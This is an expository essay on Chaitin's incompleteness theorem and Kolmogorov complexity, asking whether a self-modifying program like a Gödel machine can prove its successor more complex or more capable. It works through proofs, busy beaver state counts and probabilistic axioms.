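# Chaitin's incompleteness theorem and whether a program can prove its successor superior

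## What a self-improving program would have to prove

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem is a result in algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Gregory Chaitin showed that for every suitable system of axioms there is a fixed number such that the system cannot prove any particular string of bits to be more complex than that number, even though almost all long strings are. If a program may change its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, a limit on what it can prove may also limit how far it can improve.

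A program that plans delivery routes could be built to improve itself. Besides its planning code, it would hold a list of axioms describing its own code, the machine it runs on and its task, and a proof searcher, a routine that works through the possible proofs from those axioms one after another. The program would draft a replacement for itself and switch to it only if the searcher found a proof that the replacement was better. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a general design of this kind, in which the program may rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher. The parent is the program that does the rewriting, and the successor is the proposed replacement. The parent certifies a statement about the successor when it proves that statement from its own axioms before switching.

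The parent program must prove a specific statement about its successor, and "better" is too vague to be a theorem. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) stresses that a modification is an improvement only relative to some criterion. At least three criteria are relevant here.

The parent could try to prove that its successor is more complex than it is. Complexity seems an odd goal, but people often conflate it with capability. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the fundamental open problem of the field as whether a system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". This wording rests on the large assumption that a more capable system must be more complex.

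Or the parent could try to prove that the successor does a specific task correctly, or does it faster or more accurately than the parent. For the route planner, the claim might be that the successor returns exactly the same routes in at most half as many steps. Yampolskiy lists gains in speed, memory and error rate as the ordinary meaning of improvement, and he thinks these measures work well for software with one job. They are a poor fit for general-purpose software, where a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. If one version is better at chess and the other is better at poker, it is not obvious which is the improvement.

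A way around that difficulty is to demand success on everything up to some level of difficulty, which makes a general capability claim. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gave this idea an exact form. His programs are predictors: each reads a string of bits and guesses the next one. A predictor learns to predict an infinite sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg writes $P_n$ for the set of predictors that learn to predict every computable sequence of complexity at most $n$. A successor that belongs to $P_{2000}$, when the parent only belongs to $P_{1000}$, is better in a very broad sense. (It is also a forgiving sense, since Legg allows the predictor unlimited time and data, and any finite number of mistakes.)

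Whether Chaitin's theorem prevents the parent's proof depends on which of these three statements the parent needs to prove. Two of them explicitly involve complexity.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. The program may use any amount of time and memory. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

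The $K$ of a string of one million zeros is tiny next to its length, because a short loop can print 0 a million times. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 bits to write in binary, and the rest of the loop is the same size whatever the count. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a similar example with 10,000 ones and a less obvious one, the binary digits of π. Those digits look patternless, but a fixed program can compute any number of them, so that program and the number $n$ are enough to produce the first $n$ digits.

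The results of a million fair coin tosses can be written as a string of a million bits. One program that prints this string contains it in full, in the form "print the following", and is slightly longer than a million bits. With overwhelming probability, no program that prints the string is much shorter, because the string has no regularity that would allow a shorter program. Strings like this, whose complexity is about equal to their length, are called incompressible.

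The claim about probability follows from counting programs. There is one program of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on, so there are $2^m - 1$ programs shorter than $m$ bits. Each prints at most one string. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, so fewer than one in $2^k$ of them can have a program shorter than $n - k$ bits. For the million coin tosses, setting $k = 20$ shows that the chance of some program saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. In *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, Shen (2015) imagines a company that advertises software able to compress every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size or less, and asks why nobody should buy it. The software can't work as advertised because there are too few short files for every long file to be compressed to a different one.

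The argument proves that nearly all long strings are incompressible without identifying any of them. Someone who records a million coin tosses can be almost certain that the resulting string is incompressible, but this confidence comes from the probabilities of the tosses and is not a proof about that particular string.

The definition seems to depend on the programming language, and it does, though only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest Java program for some string is 5,000 bits long. A LISP programmer can write an interpreter for Java in LISP, attach the Java program to it, and get a LISP program that prints the same string. The LISP version is longer by the size of the interpreter, and that size is the same for every string. The argument also runs the other way, so for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

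$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C.$$

Shen compares the trick to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that includes its own decompressor. Anyone can design a language in which one chosen million-bit string has a ten-bit program, but an interpreter for that language has to contain the string, which makes $C$ correspondingly larger.

The constant is negligible when strings grow without limit, which is the case the theory is about. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that it may be large but treats it as irrelevant for long enough strings. It matters somewhat more when comparing a parent with its successor. A successor that is 50 bits more complex than the parent in one language may well be less complex in another, and neither language is the correct one, so only differences much larger than the constant are meaningful.

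### Why one direction is easy to prove

To prove that $K(x)$ is at most 1,000, it is enough to find a program of 1,000 bits or fewer that prints $x$ and halts. Checking the proof only requires running the program.

A program can automate the search for better bounds on $K(x)$ by running every program shorter than $x$ in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. This length never increases, and it reaches $K(x)$ after a finite time. Grünwald and Vitányi describe the eventual situation with a line from the statisticians Barron and Cover, "You know, but you do not know you know". Nothing indicates that the recorded length is final, because a shorter program may still be running and may yet print $x$.

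To prove that $K(x)$ is more than 1,000, one has to show that none of the roughly $2 \times 10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits or fewer outputs $x$. The main obstacle is the programs that never seem to halt, rather than the number of programs, because a proof can in principle be any length. A program that halts can be ruled out by running it and checking that its output is not $x$. But a program that has run for a trillion steps and printed nothing might be stuck in a loop, or it might be one step away from printing $x$. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell these two cases apart.

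Some of the programs that are hard to rule out are very short. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample and, if it finds one, feeds that number into a long scrambling computation and prints the result. Ruling out this program requires proving either that the search never ends, which would prove the conjecture, or that the printed result could not be $x$. Such a program takes a few hundred or a few thousand bits, and it is only one of those that must be ruled out.

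A set of axioms can prove that many programs never halt, because many loop for simple reasons. But by Chaitin's theorem, it can never do this for enough programs to prove that any program's complexity is above a fixed limit, which depends on the axioms. The natural way for the parent to prove that its successor is more complex is to prove that the parent's complexity is at most some number and that the successor's is above it. The length of the parent's code gives the first bound. The second is a lower bound, so the limit applies to it.

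### The text of a program and the function it computes

A program is a string of bits, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints its text. But whether a successor is better presumably depends on what it does, so the relevant complexity is that of the function it computes, which is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output on every input. Grünwald and Vitányi extend $K$ to functions in this way. When Legg writes $K(p)$ for a predictor $p$, he likewise means the length of the shortest program that computes the same function as $p$, even if that program looks nothing like $p$.

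A program's text can be far more complex than its function. Pasting a million coin tosses into the route planner as a comment, which the machine skips when it runs the program, raises the complexity of the text to about a million bits. The planner still returns the same routes, so the complexity of its function is unchanged. The function's complexity never exceeds the text's by more than a constant, because anyone with a short program that writes out the planner's text can add an instruction to run that text, which gives a short program for the planner's function.

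The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a function does not depend on how fast a program computes it. A slow sorting program and a fast one produce the same sorted lists, so they compute the same function, which has a single complexity. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a blog post replying to an argument that complexity rules out self-improvement, objects in part that $K$ does not measure running time, which is among the most important things for a self-improving program to reduce.

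Proofs are also harder for functions than for strings. One finished run shows that a short program outputs a given string, but to show that it computes a given function, the parent has to prove that it agrees with the original program on infinitely many inputs, which no number of runs can cover. Claims about specific capabilities often have this form too, such as "the same routes as before, for every list of addresses", and programmers do prove such claims by reasoning about the code.

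### Formal systems, consistency and soundness

The axioms and rules that the parent reasons with make up a formal system, often written $F$. The usual examples are the standard axioms of arithmetic and of set theory. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can list the theorems of $F$ one by one, forever. Shen identifies a formal system with a program that lists its theorems. He also requires its language to be rich enough to express statements like "the complexity of 010100010 is bigger than 765". The system must be able to state this but need not prove it, and for a nine-bit string the statement is false in any sensible programming language. Because the system is a program, it has a length in bits, and the number in Chaitin's theorem is roughly that length.

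A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements of arithmetic. A sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

A consistent system can still prove false statements. Suppose a program $Q$ runs forever, but $F$ cannot prove that it does. Programs like this also make lower bounds on complexity hard to prove. If we add the axiom "$Q$ halts" to $F$, the new axiom is false, but the enlarged system is still consistent. A contradiction would give a proof in $F$ that $Q$ never halts, and $F$ has no such proof.

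Both properties matter to a parent that acts on what it proves. In ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, so a parent with inconsistent axioms could certify any draft, even one that deletes the route planner. A parent that reasons in the enlarged system above would fail less dramatically. It could prove that a successor that first waits for $Q$ to finish will then plan every route correctly. It would then switch to that successor, which would hang because $Q$ never finishes.

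### Three answers

People have given three answers to whether a parent program can prove its successor superior. The first is that the limit applies to complexity, so a parent cannot prove that its successor's complexity exceeds a bound fixed by the parent's own formal system. The second, which Legg's work supports, is that the limit also applies to general capability, so past a certain level of difficulty no parent can prove that a successor succeeds on everything up to that level. The third, which Schmidhuber's design relies on, is that a parent can still prove that a successor does a stated task faster or more accurately, if its axioms are sufficient.

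## Chaitin's theorem and the size of its limit

All three answers accept Chaitin's theorem and differ over what follows from it, so its exact wording matters. Salehi and Seraji (2016), in *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property*, state it for every formal system $F$ that is consistent, has theorems that a program can list, and contains Robinson arithmetic, a short set of axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. For each such system there is a number $c$ such that, for every $e \ge c$ and every string $w$, $F$ does not prove

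$$K(w) > e.$$

The number $c$ depends on $F$ and on the programming language, but it is the same for every string. The smallest number that works is the complexity limit of $F$. (Salehi and Seraji measure a program by its place in a numbered list instead of its length in bits, which changes the value of $c$ but not the argument.)

Robinson arithmetic is so weak that it can't prove that $a + b = b + a$ for all numbers, but it can confirm the result of any finished calculation, and the proof of Chaitin's theorem needs nothing more.

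### The proof

For any number $n$, we can write a program that lists the theorems of $F$ until it finds one of the form "$K(w) > m$", where $m$ is at least $n$. The program then prints the string $w$ and halts.

Most of this program is the part that lists the theorems. Write $K(F)$ for the length of the shortest program that does that job. The number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down, and the remaining instructions take some fixed number of bits $a$. The whole program is therefore about

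$$K(F) + \log_2 n + a$$

bits long. Doubling $n$ makes the program only one bit longer, so once $n$ is large enough the program is shorter than $n$ bits. With made-up figures, suppose the listing part takes 20,000 bits, the remaining instructions take 1,000, and $n$ is 22,000. Writing 22,000 in binary takes 15 bits, so the program is 21,015 bits long.

Now suppose that $F$ proves, of some particular string, that its complexity is above 22,000. The search eventually finds such a theorem, and the program prints the string $w$ that the theorem is about. The program is 21,015 bits long, so $K(w)$ is at most 21,015 and the theorem is false.

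A consistent system can have false theorems, but $F$ can also refute this one. The program finished, and $F$ contains enough arithmetic to check its run step by step. So $F$ also proves that $K(w)$ is at most 21,015, which makes $F$ inconsistent. If $F$ is consistent, the search never ends, and $F$ cannot prove that any string has complexity above 22,000.

That last step is the only place where the proof uses consistency. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, made the stronger assumption that every lower bound $F$ proves is true. Because consistency is enough, the limit also applies to a self-modifying parent with some false axioms, as long as its axioms don't contradict each other. The limit doesn't apply to an inconsistent parent, because it can prove everything.

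Chaitin's own proof gets rid of the logarithm by making the program measure itself. He defines a special-purpose computer whose input is a row of $k$ zeros, then a one, then a program $p$ that lists the theorems of $F$. The computer counts the length of this input, adds $k$, and searches for a theorem that puts some string's complexity above the total. Simulating this computer on the standard one costs a fixed number of bits, and Chaitin sets $k$ equal to that cost. If the search succeeded, the standard computer would have a program for the string of at most

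$$(\text{length of } p + k + 1) + k$$

bits, which is exactly the total that the string's complexity supposedly exceeds. Since $k$ does not depend on the axioms, the limit is at most the length of $p$ plus the constant $2k + 1$. People usually summarise this by saying that $N$ bits of axioms cannot prove any string's complexity to be above $N + c$, with the same $c$ for all systems.

The same paper extends the result from strings to the sets that programs list. These include the functions that programs compute, because a program can list a function's pairs of input and output. A function is never much more complex than the text of a program that computes it, so a proof that a successor's function has complexity above some number would give a proof that the successor's text has complexity above nearly the same number. The parent therefore can't avoid the limit by reasoning about the function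 its successor computes instead of the successor's code.

### The Berry paradox

The searching program comes from a puzzle that Bertrand Russell published early in the twentieth century and credited to G. G. Berry. Only finitely many English phrases have fewer than a billion words, so some positive integers take at least a billion words to specify, and one of these is the smallest. But "the smallest positive integer that takes at least a billion words to specify" is a thirteen-word phrase that specifies that integer.

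In his 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin turns the puzzle into a theorem by replacing the vague idea of specifying a number in words with that of a computer program printing it. The phrase becomes "the smallest positive integer that no program of fewer than $N$ bits prints". That integer exists, and there is no paradox as long as no short program can find it. If a program could compute $K$, a short program could find that integer, so no program can compute $K$.

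The other change is to ask for the first integer that $F$ can *prove* to need at least $N$ bits. A program can search for this integer by checking all possible proofs in order of size. The program is about $\log_2 N$ bits long plus a constant for the proof checker. When $N$ is large, this is far less than $N$, so the search must fail, which means $F$ cannot prove that any integer needs at least $N$ bits.

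Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 started from a different paradox, "this statement is false", which he changed to "this statement is unprovable". When Chaitin phoned him in 1974 to describe the new proof, Gödel replied, "It doesn't matter which paradox you use."

### Strings above the limit

Gödel's proof contains a recipe that turns any suitable set of axioms into a specific true sentence that the axioms do not prove. Salehi and Seraji show that only half of such a recipe is possible for Chaitin's theorem. A program can calculate from the axioms a number $c$ such that they never prove that a specific string has complexity above $c$. But no program can produce, for every such set of axioms, a string whose complexity is above $c$.

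If a program could do this, we could start from Robinson arithmetic, have the program produce a string $w$ with complexity above the system's $c$, and add the true statement "$K(w) > c$" as a new axiom. We could then repeat this forever with each enlarged system. A program could list all the added axioms, and they are all true, so together with Robinson arithmetic they form a consistent system to which Chaitin's theorem applies. That system must have a limit, which is impossible because its axioms include lower bounds on complexity that grow without end.

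All but finitely many strings have complexity above the limit, because there are only finitely many short programs. According to nLab, an online mathematics reference, $F$ may be able to prove this and still be unable to prove that any particular string is above the limit. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove by counting programs that fewer than one in a million strings of $c + 21$ bits have complexity $c$ or less.

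If $F$ is sound, it also cannot prove that $K(w) \le c$ for a string whose complexity exceeds $c$, because that would be false. If $F$ is merely consistent, it can prove this falsehood for only finitely many strings. $F$ can prove by elementary counting that no more strings satisfy $K(w) \le c$ than there are programs of length at most $c$, so it would be inconsistent if it proved the bound for more strings than that. For all the remaining strings, $F$ neither proves nor refutes $K(w) \le c$.

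More axioms can raise the limit. In the 1974 paper, Chaitin describes one axiom that does it very economically, the exact number $h$ of programs of at most $n$ bits that halt. Given $h$, one can run all those programs in parallel until $h$ of them have finished, and the rest will never halt. The finished ones show which strings have complexity $n$ or less, and every other string has complexity above $n$. Writing down $h$ takes about $n$ bits, so this system pays one bit of axioms for each bit of the limit, which by Chaitin's theorem is the best possible rate up to a constant. The proofs are enormously long, though, and nobody knows $h$ for any but very small $n$. (An ordinary system may have a limit far lower than its length would allow, so the limit is a doubtful measure of a system's strength.)

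### Elegant programs

Chaitin also put the result in terms of programs instead of strings. In *Algorithmic Information Theory Some Recollections* (2007), he calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language produces the same output. Every output a program can produce has at least one elegant program, the shortest that produces it, so there are infinitely many elegant programs. But $F$ can prove only finitely many programs to be elegant.

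A program $P$ can search the proofs of $F$ for one showing that some program larger than $P$ is elegant, then run that program and return its output. If the search succeeded, $P$ would be a smaller program with the same output, so the larger program would not be elegant. Assuming that $F$ proves only true statements, the search never succeeds. $P$ consists mostly of the routine that lists the theorems of $F$, so no program much larger than that routine can be proved elegant in $F$. A parent may well be able to prove that a shorter draft does the same job as a longer one, but it can't prove that a draft beyond a certain size is as short as possible.

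For more than twenty years the constants in these theorems had no numerical values, because the standard computer in the theory was an abstraction that nobody had programmed. In the 1990s Chaitin designed his own versions of the programming language LISP to measure them. For example, the complexity of a pair of objects is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus a constant. In *How to Run Algorithmic Information Theory on a Computer*, Chaitin describes his relief that this constant was only 140 bits, or twenty characters of LISP at seven bits each, when for all he had known it could have been $10^{99}$.

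In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin measures a formal system by the shortest LISP expression that displays all its theorems. He shows that the system cannot prove that an expression is elegant if the expression is more than 378 characters longer than this shortest one. For complexity measured in bits, he finds that a system of $N$ bits cannot prove a lower bound above $N + 2{,}359$. Three later versions of his LISP reduce the 2,359 to 1,127, 994 and 735. Each version is a different language, so the smaller constants are not more accurate values of the original one. Chaitin leans towards the version with the smallest constants, but treats the choice as partly a matter of taste.

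### How large the limit is

A constant of 2,359 bits is about 300 bytes, so for most systems the limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that can list the theorems. In *Surprises in Logic*, Baez (2016) asked a programmer friend, Bruce Smith, how long such a program would be for Peano arithmetic in a language like Python. Smith thought the hardest part would be checking whether a proof is valid, which would take a few dozen rules of a few lines each. He estimated that the whole program would be a few hundred lines of code, or a few thousand bytes after simple compression, and perhaps much less with real effort.

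That puts the complexity limit of Peano arithmetic at a few kilobytes (about 20,000 or 30,000 bits) or less. This is an informed guess, since Smith did not write the program. Baez also warns that a strange enough choice of language or axioms can make the limit as large or as small as one likes, so figures like this only make sense for reasonable choices.

For set theory, programs that people have built provide harder evidence. It concerns halting, which is closely related to complexity. If $F$ could settle whether each program up to some length halts, we could run all those that do and collect their outputs. The first string missing from the collection would then be provably more complex than that length. From this and his main theorem, Chaitin shows that there is always a program only slightly longer than $F$ that runs forever, although $F$ cannot prove that it does.

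The search for small programs of this kind uses Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The size of a machine is its number of states, and for each state the table has one entry for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver number BB($n$), the largest number of steps that an $n$-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. If $F$ could prove the value of BB($n$), it could settle, for every $n$-state machine, whether it halts from a blank tape, because a machine that is still running after BB($n$) steps will run forever. So if there is even one $n$-state machine that $F$ can't settle, $F$ can't prove the value of BB($n$).

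One such machine for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of mathematics, lists all the proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this machine runs forever. The program in Chaitin's proof works the same way but searches for a proof of a different kind of statement.

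These machines used to be enormous. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes one with 7,910 states, down from 340,943 in the thesis of the same title by Yedidia (2015). The 2016 paper avoids listing the theorems directly, on the ground that this would take a huge number of states. As it turned out, direct listing was cheaper. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) reports a 748-state machine that looks explicitly for a contradiction in ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice added. (The addition makes no difference to which machines the system can prove to run forever.)

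The record then fell slowly, reaching 432 states in August 2025, and has fallen quickly since. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four new records from October 2026. The latest, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states, and he checked it in the proof assistant Rocq with help from the language model Claude.

A 215-state machine has 430 entries in its table. Each entry needs one bit for the symbol to write, one for the direction to move, and eight for the next state, so the whole machine fits in 4,300 bits, or about 540 bytes. To become Chaitin's program, it would also have to recognise theorems about Kolmogorov complexity and print a string. Recognising those theorems requires defining, in the language of set theory, what it means for a program to print a string, which could take a lot of space. Even if these additions tripled the machine's size, the limit for set theory would be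 under two kilobytes. This is a rough estimate, not a proved bound, but it suggests that Smith's guess of a few thousand bytes for the much weaker Peano arithmetic was cautious.

Strengthening the axioms may require few additional states. In February 2026 Matthew House took the 432-state machine and added axioms that make set theory considerably stronger, including one equivalent to the existence of certain very large infinite sets. The resulting machine has 493 states.

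These figures are all upper bounds, and the actual limits could be far lower. *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Stérin and The bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870 by working through 181,385,789 machines, and ZF is strong enough for the proof. So the smallest machine that ZF can't settle has between 6 and 215 states. Scott Aaronson once conjectured that ZFC can't determine BB(20) and Peano arithmetic can't determine BB(10). After new results showed that BB(6) is far larger than previously known, he suggested in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (Aaronson, 2025) that ZFC might already fail at 7, 8 or 9 states.

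The table of a 7-state machine takes only 70 bits, but this doesn't necessarily limit set theory to proving complexities of about 70 bits or less. Even if $F$ can't prove that a machine runs forever, it might still be able to prove that the machine would print something other than $w$ if it halted. An unsettled machine blocks a lower bound on $K(w)$ only if $F$ can't rule out $w$ as its output. Baez thinks that finding the exact limit for a given language and system is hard and perhaps impossible.

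### A comparison with a neural network

A neural network with 70 billion 16-bit weights is stored in a file of about 1.1 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes, which is more than 40 million times as long as a 3,000-byte program. If Smith's estimate is about right, Chaitin's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the shortest program to output this file is longer than a few kilobytes.

Few people would expect a program that short to print the weights of a trained network. But the obvious facts about the weights file give only upper bounds on the length of the shortest program that prints it. One bound is the file's own length, and another is the combined length of the training code, data and random seed, since repeating the training exactly would produce the same weights.

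Short programs can also do surprising things. Baez mentions one of less than 4 kilobytes that, with help from the operating system and graphics drivers, produces an animated flight over an alien landscape. He imagines a program of a few kilobytes that outputs a video of the whole history of the universe, up to the moment someone writes that program. Nobody can prove that no such program exists, though Baez can't prove that one does.

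The comparison assumes that the parent reasons from general axioms such as those of arithmetic or set theory. A parent built to Schmidhuber's design also has axioms that describe its own code. If the parent is a network of this size, those axioms are over a trillion bits long, and the bound of $N + c$ also rises to over a trillion bits. The actual limit need not rise with it, because an axiom that only records the code just names a long string, and having a name for the string doesn't let the parent prove anything new about which programs could print it.

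## The case that no program can certify a more complex successor

Chaitin's bound of $N + c$ is very high for a parent whose axioms describe its own long code, so it seems the parent could still prove a lot about complexity. The parent might also avoid the limit by comparing two complexities without giving a value for either.

Some comparisons of this kind are easy to prove. Suppose the successor contains the parent's whole text, marked off at both ends. Adding a short instruction to cut out the marked part turns any program that prints the successor into one that prints the parent. The parent can therefore prove that its successor is at most slightly simpler than itself, without computing the complexity of either.

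But the parent can't prove that its successor is more complex than itself by more than a small constant, and the proof is a variation on Chaitin's. The argument below is a reconstruction. The writers who come closest to it argue from what a program can output and don't use Chaitin's theorem to derive a limit on what it can certify.

### Comparing the successor with the parent

Let $s$ be the parent's text and $F$ the formal system its proof searcher uses. Assume for now that $F$ is sound. Since the proof searcher is part of $s$, a short routine can find it there and start it.

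For any number $m$, consider a program that begins with the shortest program for $s$ and runs it to obtain $s$. It then finds the proof searcher inside $s$ and lists the theorems of $F$ until it reaches one of the form

$$K(y) > K(s) + m$$

for some particular string $y$. It prints $y$ and halts. The length of this program is about

$$K(s) + 2\log_2 m + c,$$

where $c$ covers the fixed instructions. The logarithm is doubled because the computer has to be able to tell where $m$ ends and the program for $s$ begins. One way to do this is to write every bit of $m$ twice and then add the marker 01.

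Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed instructions take 1,000 bits and $m$ is 1,100. In binary, 1,100 has 11 digits, so encoding it takes 24 bits, including the doubling and the marker. The whole program is then 1,024 bits longer than the shortest program for $s$. If $F$ proved that some string $y$ is more than 1,100 bits more complex than the parent, this program would print such a $y$, whose complexity would be at most $K(s) + 1{,}024$. The theorem would be false, so $F$, being sound, proves no such theorem about any string.

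The constant doesn't grow with the parent, except for the few bits that may be needed to locate the proof searcher in the text, about 40 for a text of a trillion bits. It is therefore nearly the same for a route planner of a few kilobytes and a network of 140 gigabytes. Axioms about the parent's own code don't raise the constant either, however many there are, because anyone who has $s$ has those too.

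### Soundness and consistency

Chaitin's theorem needs only the assumption that $F$ is consistent, because $F$ can verify the finished run of the search program and so refute its own theorem. That argument seems to fail here, because the search program begins with the shortest program for $s$, and $F$ usually can't prove which program that is or how long it is. (By Chaitin's result on elegant programs, $F$ can prove that a program is the shortest only up to a certain size.) So we seem to have to assume that the theorems of $F$ are true.

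The argument does not require the value of $K(s)$ if $F$ is strong enough. $F$ can then prove that if any program $p$ prints $s$, putting the search instructions in front of $p$ gives a program that prints $y$ and is 1,024 bits longer than $p$. This holds for the shortest such $p$, so $F$ proves that $K(y)$ is at most $K(s) + 1{,}024$, which contradicts the theorem that started the argument.

This step requires $F$ to reason about all programs at once, which may take more than the ability to check finished calculations. Peano arithmetic is strong enough. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) assumes throughout that Peano arithmetic can prove the standard properties of Kolmogorov complexity, including that the chosen programming language is optimal up to a constant. Assuming soundness makes the proof shorter and may be necessary if the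 parent's axioms are very weak, but consistency is enough for a parent that reasons in Peano arithmetic or set theory.

### Closed and open parents

The theorem rules out a proof, but whether the unprovable statement could be true depends on where the successor comes from.

A parent program is closed if it receives no input and no random bits. Its text then determines everything it does, including its choice of successor. Adding the instruction "run this and print the successor it chooses" to the shortest program that outputs the parent gives a program that prints the successor, so the successor's complexity is at most the parent's plus a constant. The claim that a closed parent's successor is much more complex is therefore false. A sound system can't prove a false claim, so Chaitin's theorem isn't needed to rule out a proof.

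A closed parent could still list every possible string as a draft, and nearly all the long ones would be more complex than the parent. But once it selects one by a rule, the parent's text and the rule together are a short description of that string. The search program in the proof above is a closed parent whose rule is to pick the first draft it can prove to be much more complex.

A machine can print a successor slightly more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc showed this in June 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, using a machine that prints a copy of itself whose model number is one higher. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some descendant must be more complex than the first. The parent of the earliest such descendant is no more complex than the first machine, so it has printed something more complex than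 itself.

The growth is extremely slow, though, because the first machine and the model number are enough to reconstruct any descendant. After a billion generations, the model number takes 30 bits, or about 60 with the doubling. Yampolskiy reports a similar result by Matt Mahoney, that when each program writes the next, the complexity of the $n$th program grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* cites more general results by Leonid Levin, which bound how much information any computation can add.

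An open parent receives input or random bits, which can make its successor much more complex. Thomas McCabe (2008), who quotes de Blanc's example in his reply, states the general rule that a program's output is at most as complex as the program and its input together, plus a small constant. He adds that the input to any real device is hugely complex, so he considers the issue moot. He is right about what a parent can output. But the open parent matters to the question of what a parent can prove, because the claim that its successor is more complex can be true and still have no proof.

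### Ten thousand coin flips

Suppose the parent flips a fair coin 10,000 times and appends the results to its own text as a comment. This is its successor. By the counting argument, the chance that the flips have a program more than 20 bits shorter than themselves is below one in a million. Knowing the parent's text doesn't help to compress them, because the coin had nothing to do with it. So the successor is almost certainly close to 10,000 bits more complex than the parent. (The exact figure is uncertain by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the parent's complexity, perhaps a hundred bits or so for a very large parent.)

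With the made-up constant from before, $F$ can't prove that the successor is even 1,100 bits more complex. Chaitin's original theorem isn't enough to show this. Estimates for Peano arithmetic put its limit at no more than 20,000 or 30,000 bits, which doesn't rule out a proof that a particular 10,000-bit string is incompressible. For a parent with a trillion bits of axioms, the bound is higher still.

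The parent can still prove, by counting programs, that its procedure almost always gives an incompressible string, but it can't prove that the particular string it got is incompressible.

Adding a comment can make the successor more complex, but it doesn't make it better, since the machine skips the comment. This weakens the theorem as a barrier to self-improvement. An open parent can easily become more complex, and greater complexity, which it can't certify, isn't in itself an improvement. The barrier matters only if useful changes also require more complexity, which is a separate question.

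### Adding complexity as an axiom

If the parent is almost certain that its string is incompressible, it could add that statement to its axioms. Bienvenu and colleagues study the effect of adding such axioms to Peano arithmetic. In their simplest case, one flips a coin $n$ times and adds the axiom that the resulting string has complexity at least $n - 1000$. The chance that the axiom is false is below $2^{-1000}$, which is small enough to ignore even after a very large number of repetitions.

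Bienvenu and colleagues also allow a more general rule. If the system has proved that at most a fraction $\delta$ of the members of some finite set lack a property, one may pick a member at random and add the axiom that it has the property. Doing so uses up $\delta$ of a risk budget fixed at the start, and the process stops when the budget runs out. They prove that the chance of ending up with any false statement is at most the initial budget.

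So a parent that accepts such axioms can certify that its successor is more complex, because it has more or less assumed so. If the string does have a short program, $F$ can refute the axiom by running that program. The enlarged system is then inconsistent, and the parent could certify any draft. The chance of this is below one in a million with a margin of 20 bits, and negligible with a margin of 1,000 bits.

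The new axiom is of very little use for proving anything else. Bienvenu and colleagues show that if a random procedure of this kind proves a statement fixed in advance with probability greater than its budget, then Peano arithmetic proves that statement without new axioms. Suppose the statement is that the route planner always finds the shortest route, and that more than one in $2^{20}$ of the possible coin results would give an axiom that implies it. $F$ can prove by counting that at most one in $2^{20}$ of the strings are compressible by more than 20 bits, so at least one of these axioms must be true. Since they all imply the statement, $F$ can prove it without using coins or identifying the true axiom.

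*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* quotes Chaitin's argument that mathematicians should accept new axioms that are not self-evident if they are "justified by their fertile consequences". An axiom about a random string has few such consequences.

Using coin tosses in a proof may still save time. The argument about the route planner combines a separate proof for each helpful string, so the proof without coins can be exponentially longer than the one with them. Bienvenu and colleagues show that this extra length can't always be avoided unless NP (problems whose solutions can be checked quickly) equals PSPACE (problems that can be solved with a modest amount of memory), and most computer scientists expect the two to differ. The savings come from the general rule, in steps such as checking whether two polynomials are equal by comparing them at one random point. They could well matter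 to a parent program with limited time to search for proofs.

For a few incompressible strings, an axiom stating that the string is incompressible would let $F$ prove much more. Let $r_n$ be the first string of $n$ bits, in alphabetical order, with complexity at least $n$. If $F$ has the axiom that $r_n$ is incompressible, it can run all programs shorter than $n$ bits until every $n$-bit string before $r_n$ has appeared as an output. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that any program shorter than about $n$ bits that ever halts has done so by then, since otherwise its running time would give a short way to compute $r_n$. $F$ can therefore prove that every such program still running will run forever. With $n$ at 10,000, that would probably settle Goldbach's conjecture.

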